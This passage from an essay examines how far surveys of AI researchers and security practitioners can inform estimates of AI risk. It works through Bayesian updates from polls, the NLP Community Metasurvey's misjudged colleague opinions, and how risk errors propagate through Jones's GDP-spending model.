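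Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting AI development is not such a policy and would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what a restriction would do to it, and that a sensible policy should also hold up if the risk turns out to be high. They reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. This is a political view, and someone who rejects it could accept everything they say about forecasting and still want restrictions.

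In *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends probabilities because, unlike vague warnings, they let people check later who predicted AI progress accurately. This is a good reason to publish forecasts of milestones, but not of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they write that a simple survey of researchers "is misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers." A minister who has heard that no serious researcher worries about AI would be wrong to ignore ESPAI, because it is evidence against that claim.

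### Two updates from 10%

How far a result should move an estimate depends on the estimate beforehand and on the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that AI agents will cause serious breaches at many large companies within two years. A poll then finds that nine in ten security staff are concerned. As in the invented example at the start, that result is 95% likely if the risk is high and 80% likely if it is low.

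Out of 1,000 situations like this one, the risk would be high in 100, and 95 of those would produce a poll showing that practitioners are worried. The risk would be low in the other 900, and 720 of those would produce the same result. The risk is therefore high in 95 of the 815 situations with that result, or about 12%, so the poll raises the estimate from 10% by less than two percentage points.

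Now suppose the evidence is an independent audit of randomly chosen companies that finds more than a set number of break-ins through agents. If that finding is 60% likely when the risk is high and 15% likely when it is low, the likelihood ratio is 4:

| Evidence | Chance if the risk is high | Chance if the risk is low | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least nine in ten are concerned | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 12% |
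| Fewer than nine in ten are concerned | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 3% |
| The audit finds many break-ins | 60% | 15% | 4 | 31% |

In the middle row, an alarming poll barely changes the estimate because everyone expected it. A calm poll would have been a surprise and should have cut the estimate by more than two-thirds. Calm results make few headlines, so readers mostly see alarming ones, which give them little new information.

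Combining similar polls doesn't move an estimate of risk much further. Raising it from 10% to 50% would take 13 independent polls, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, and polls of the same profession aren't independent because the respondents tend to worry about the same things.

These inputs are illustrative, but one could estimate them. The starting figure should come from incident records where they exist, such as the share of large companies that had a comparable breach in each of the past few years. For the likelihood ratio, a researcher could collect old polls about technologies whose record is now known, such as cloud storage or employees' own phones. Suppose she finds 20, each about a different technology. Eight of the technologies led to serious harm, and seven of those had worried at least nine in ten respondents. The other twelve proved manageable, but nine of those had also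 worried at least nine in ten. The ratio is (7 ÷ 8) ÷ (9 ÷ 12), or about 1.2. If one of those last nine polls had fallen below nine in ten, the ratio would be about 1.3, so the estimate is rough, but it is much better than none.

A pollster can also add a familiar technology with a good safety record to the list, to see how much concern respondents express about almost anything. If respondents in sectors with more recorded incidents don't report more concern, the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

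None of these methods works for ESPAI's extinction question, because there are no past cases of a technology wiping out humanity to compare researchers' answers against. This is a form of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about past cases. Someone who thinks the likelihood ratio could be anything from 1 to 4 can say only that a prior of 10% should end up between 10% and 31%.

### What practitioners believe

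Surveys have five main uses in discussions of AI risk, and they are best at showing what practitioners believe. Respondents know their own opinions best, so the main dangers are bad wording and non-response. The usual alternative, asking someone who knows the field, is also less reliable than it sounds.

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, tested how well researchers know one another's views. Their NLP Community Metasurvey covered natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and is the source of the 36% who thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. In May and June 2022 respondents agreed or disagreed with about 30 statements. They also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, by choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The average guesses were often far off:

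| Statement | Average guess | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The field should make more use of other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| Models trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 49% | 51% |

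The 30-point error about scaling was the largest in the survey. Researchers who did not share the enthusiasm for ever-larger models apparently thought that about half of their colleagues did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling had given a misleading picture of the field.

Some of this pattern may come from the format. Respondents with no idea would sensibly pick the middle band, which pulls the average guess towards 50%. This makes respondents appear to underestimate popular views and overestimate unpopular ones, and it makes their guesses look accurate when opinion is divided. That may be why they seemed to know that colleagues were split over artificial general intelligence, which 58% thought should be a significant priority. But the format can't explain every error. Half of respondents thought most recent research on explainable models was on the wrong track,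 but the average guess was 36%.

Confidence did not predict accuracy, as Kahneman and Klein would have expected. The 5% who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, while those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5.

The "actual" figures also have weaknesses. The 327 respondents in the target group were about 5% of those eligible, 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional association. Some guesses may therefore have been closer to the whole field's views than the table implies. The gap between guessed and actual agreement on the question about other disciplines still seems reliable, because 68% of respondents in industry and 85% of those in universities agreed, both well above the average guess of 53%.

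So a survey with a poor response rate can still correct people's beliefs about their own field. The same finding is a reason for caution about questions that ask experts to predict their colleagues' answers, as LEAP's question about "rapid" progress did.

### Experience, trends and rankings

After measuring what practitioners believe, surveys are most useful for collecting reports of recent experience. People who handle incidents get feedback on them, and others can sometimes check their answers against records. Surveys may also capture details that records leave out. Jackson and colleagues note that public databases of software flaws typically don't record AI's part in finding or exploiting a flaw, even when other sources confirm it. Surveys are weaker evidence of experience than of belief because respondents can be sincerely mistaken about what happened, especially about whether an attacker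 used AI.

Tracking change comes third. If the question and the audience stay the same, a constant bias cancels out in a comparison between years, as with ESPAI's forecast dates. But the comparison only measures a change in opinion, which may follow news coverage more closely than actual risk.

In a long-running survey series, published results can also influence later answers. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move toward a number people have just heard. If you ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and ask another group the same question with $30,000, their estimates of the average price can differ by as much as $35,000. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the XPT's published medians to anchor later forecasters. ESPAI's 5% has appeared in headlines around the world, so some of the researchers who give 5%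 next time may be remembering it. Stable answers would then be weaker evidence of a stable belief than they seem.

Ranking risks for study is less reliable, because the biases differ from one risk to another and don't cancel. Touzet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, warn that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure or to a theoretical danger that everyone is discussing. Duller, more common risks then rank too low. A ranking can still help decide what to investigate, though it can't justify a ban, because mistakes in choosing what to study do little harm. If a research funder studies the third most serious risk before the second, it loses some time, and the study itself may reveal the error. Jackson and colleagues similarly say of risk models that rough, directional estimates may be good enough for choosing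 priorities, while a legal threshold may call for cautious upper limits.

Surveys are weakest as a source of absolute probabilities for rare catastrophes. Respondents have had no practice or feedback in estimating them, the wording of the question can double the answer, and nobody can estimate the likelihood ratio. Mistakes are also serious, because these estimates could justify spending or bans on a huge scale.

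### How an error travels through a risk model

People who build risk models need such a probability anyway. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) calculates what share of GDP would be worth spending each year to make AI safer. Jones cites ESPAI's medians of 5% and 10% as a sign that experts take the risk seriously, but chooses a more cautious baseline of 1% over roughly the next decade. In slides from August 2025, Jones uses the survey more directly, comparing its 5% with the 0.3% mortality risk from Covid-19, which led the United States to give up about 4% of GDP, and asking whether AI deserves at least as much.

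The calculation starts from the value that American agencies put on a life, about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones then assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, taking 1% down to 0.75%. A simplified version of the result is

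share of GDP to spend each year ≈ value of the removable risk − 20%

where the value is also a share of one year's GDP, and the 20% reflects how hard the risk is to reduce. At the 1% baseline the removable risk is worth about 60%. If the true risk is half as large, the value falls to 30%, but the 20% stays the same. If the risk is a tenth as large, the value is only 6%, and no spending is worthwhile.

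The simplified version exaggerates large amounts, so the table uses the full equation. Jones gives the results up to 2%. The last two rows come from solving the same equation with ESPAI's medians and the other baseline values unchanged:

| Risk without any spending | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 5% (ESPAI, "future AI advances") | about 33% |
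| 10% (ESPAI, "human inability to control" AI) | about 40% |

Spending therefore does not change in proportion to an error in the risk estimate. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises spending by less than half, halving it cuts spending by almost half, and dividing it by ten eliminates spending altogether. ESPAI's two wordings lead to spending levels that differ by about 7% of American GDP, or roughly $2 trillion a year. The answer format could matter even more. Members of the public put the chance of human extinction at 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another, which would imply spending a third of GDP and nothing, respectively.

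Jones handles the uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with different inputs. When the risk is drawn evenly from 0% to 2%, the average recommended spending is 8.1% of GDP, and in a third of the runs it is zero. When the range is 0% to 10%, the average is 20.7%. Someone still has to choose the range, and Touzet and colleagues caution that such simulations are only as good as their inputs.

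Jones's more modest conclusions hold up better if the risk estimate is wrong. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as unable to name the right amount to spend but sure that it is far above current spending. The slides suggest that $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. With the other baseline values unchanged, that amount is justified for any risk above about 0.24%. The conclusion would still hold if the 1% risk estimate were four times too high, but not if it were ten times too high.

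The survey's 5% figure also measures a different risk from the one in Jones's model. The model uses the risk of death within about a decade if nobody spends anything on prevention. ESPAI's main question has no deadline, includes disempowerment, and lets respondents assume whatever precautions they expect. The missing deadline makes 5% too high for the model, and the expected precautions make it too low. One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that a risk "without prevention" makes sense for AI, since companies routinely work on making their systems controllable when they build a product.

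Other modellers ask experts about the parts of a risk instead of the whole. Barrett and colleagues (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025) split a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company into ten factors. They ask experts how each factor would change if an AI system could complete each of five test tasks. Each expert gives 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason, over at least two rounds that take weeks or months. These questions are much closer to security specialists' everyday work. But small errors can compound when a model multiplies its factors. If an expert put each of ten factors 20% too high, the product would be about six times too high.
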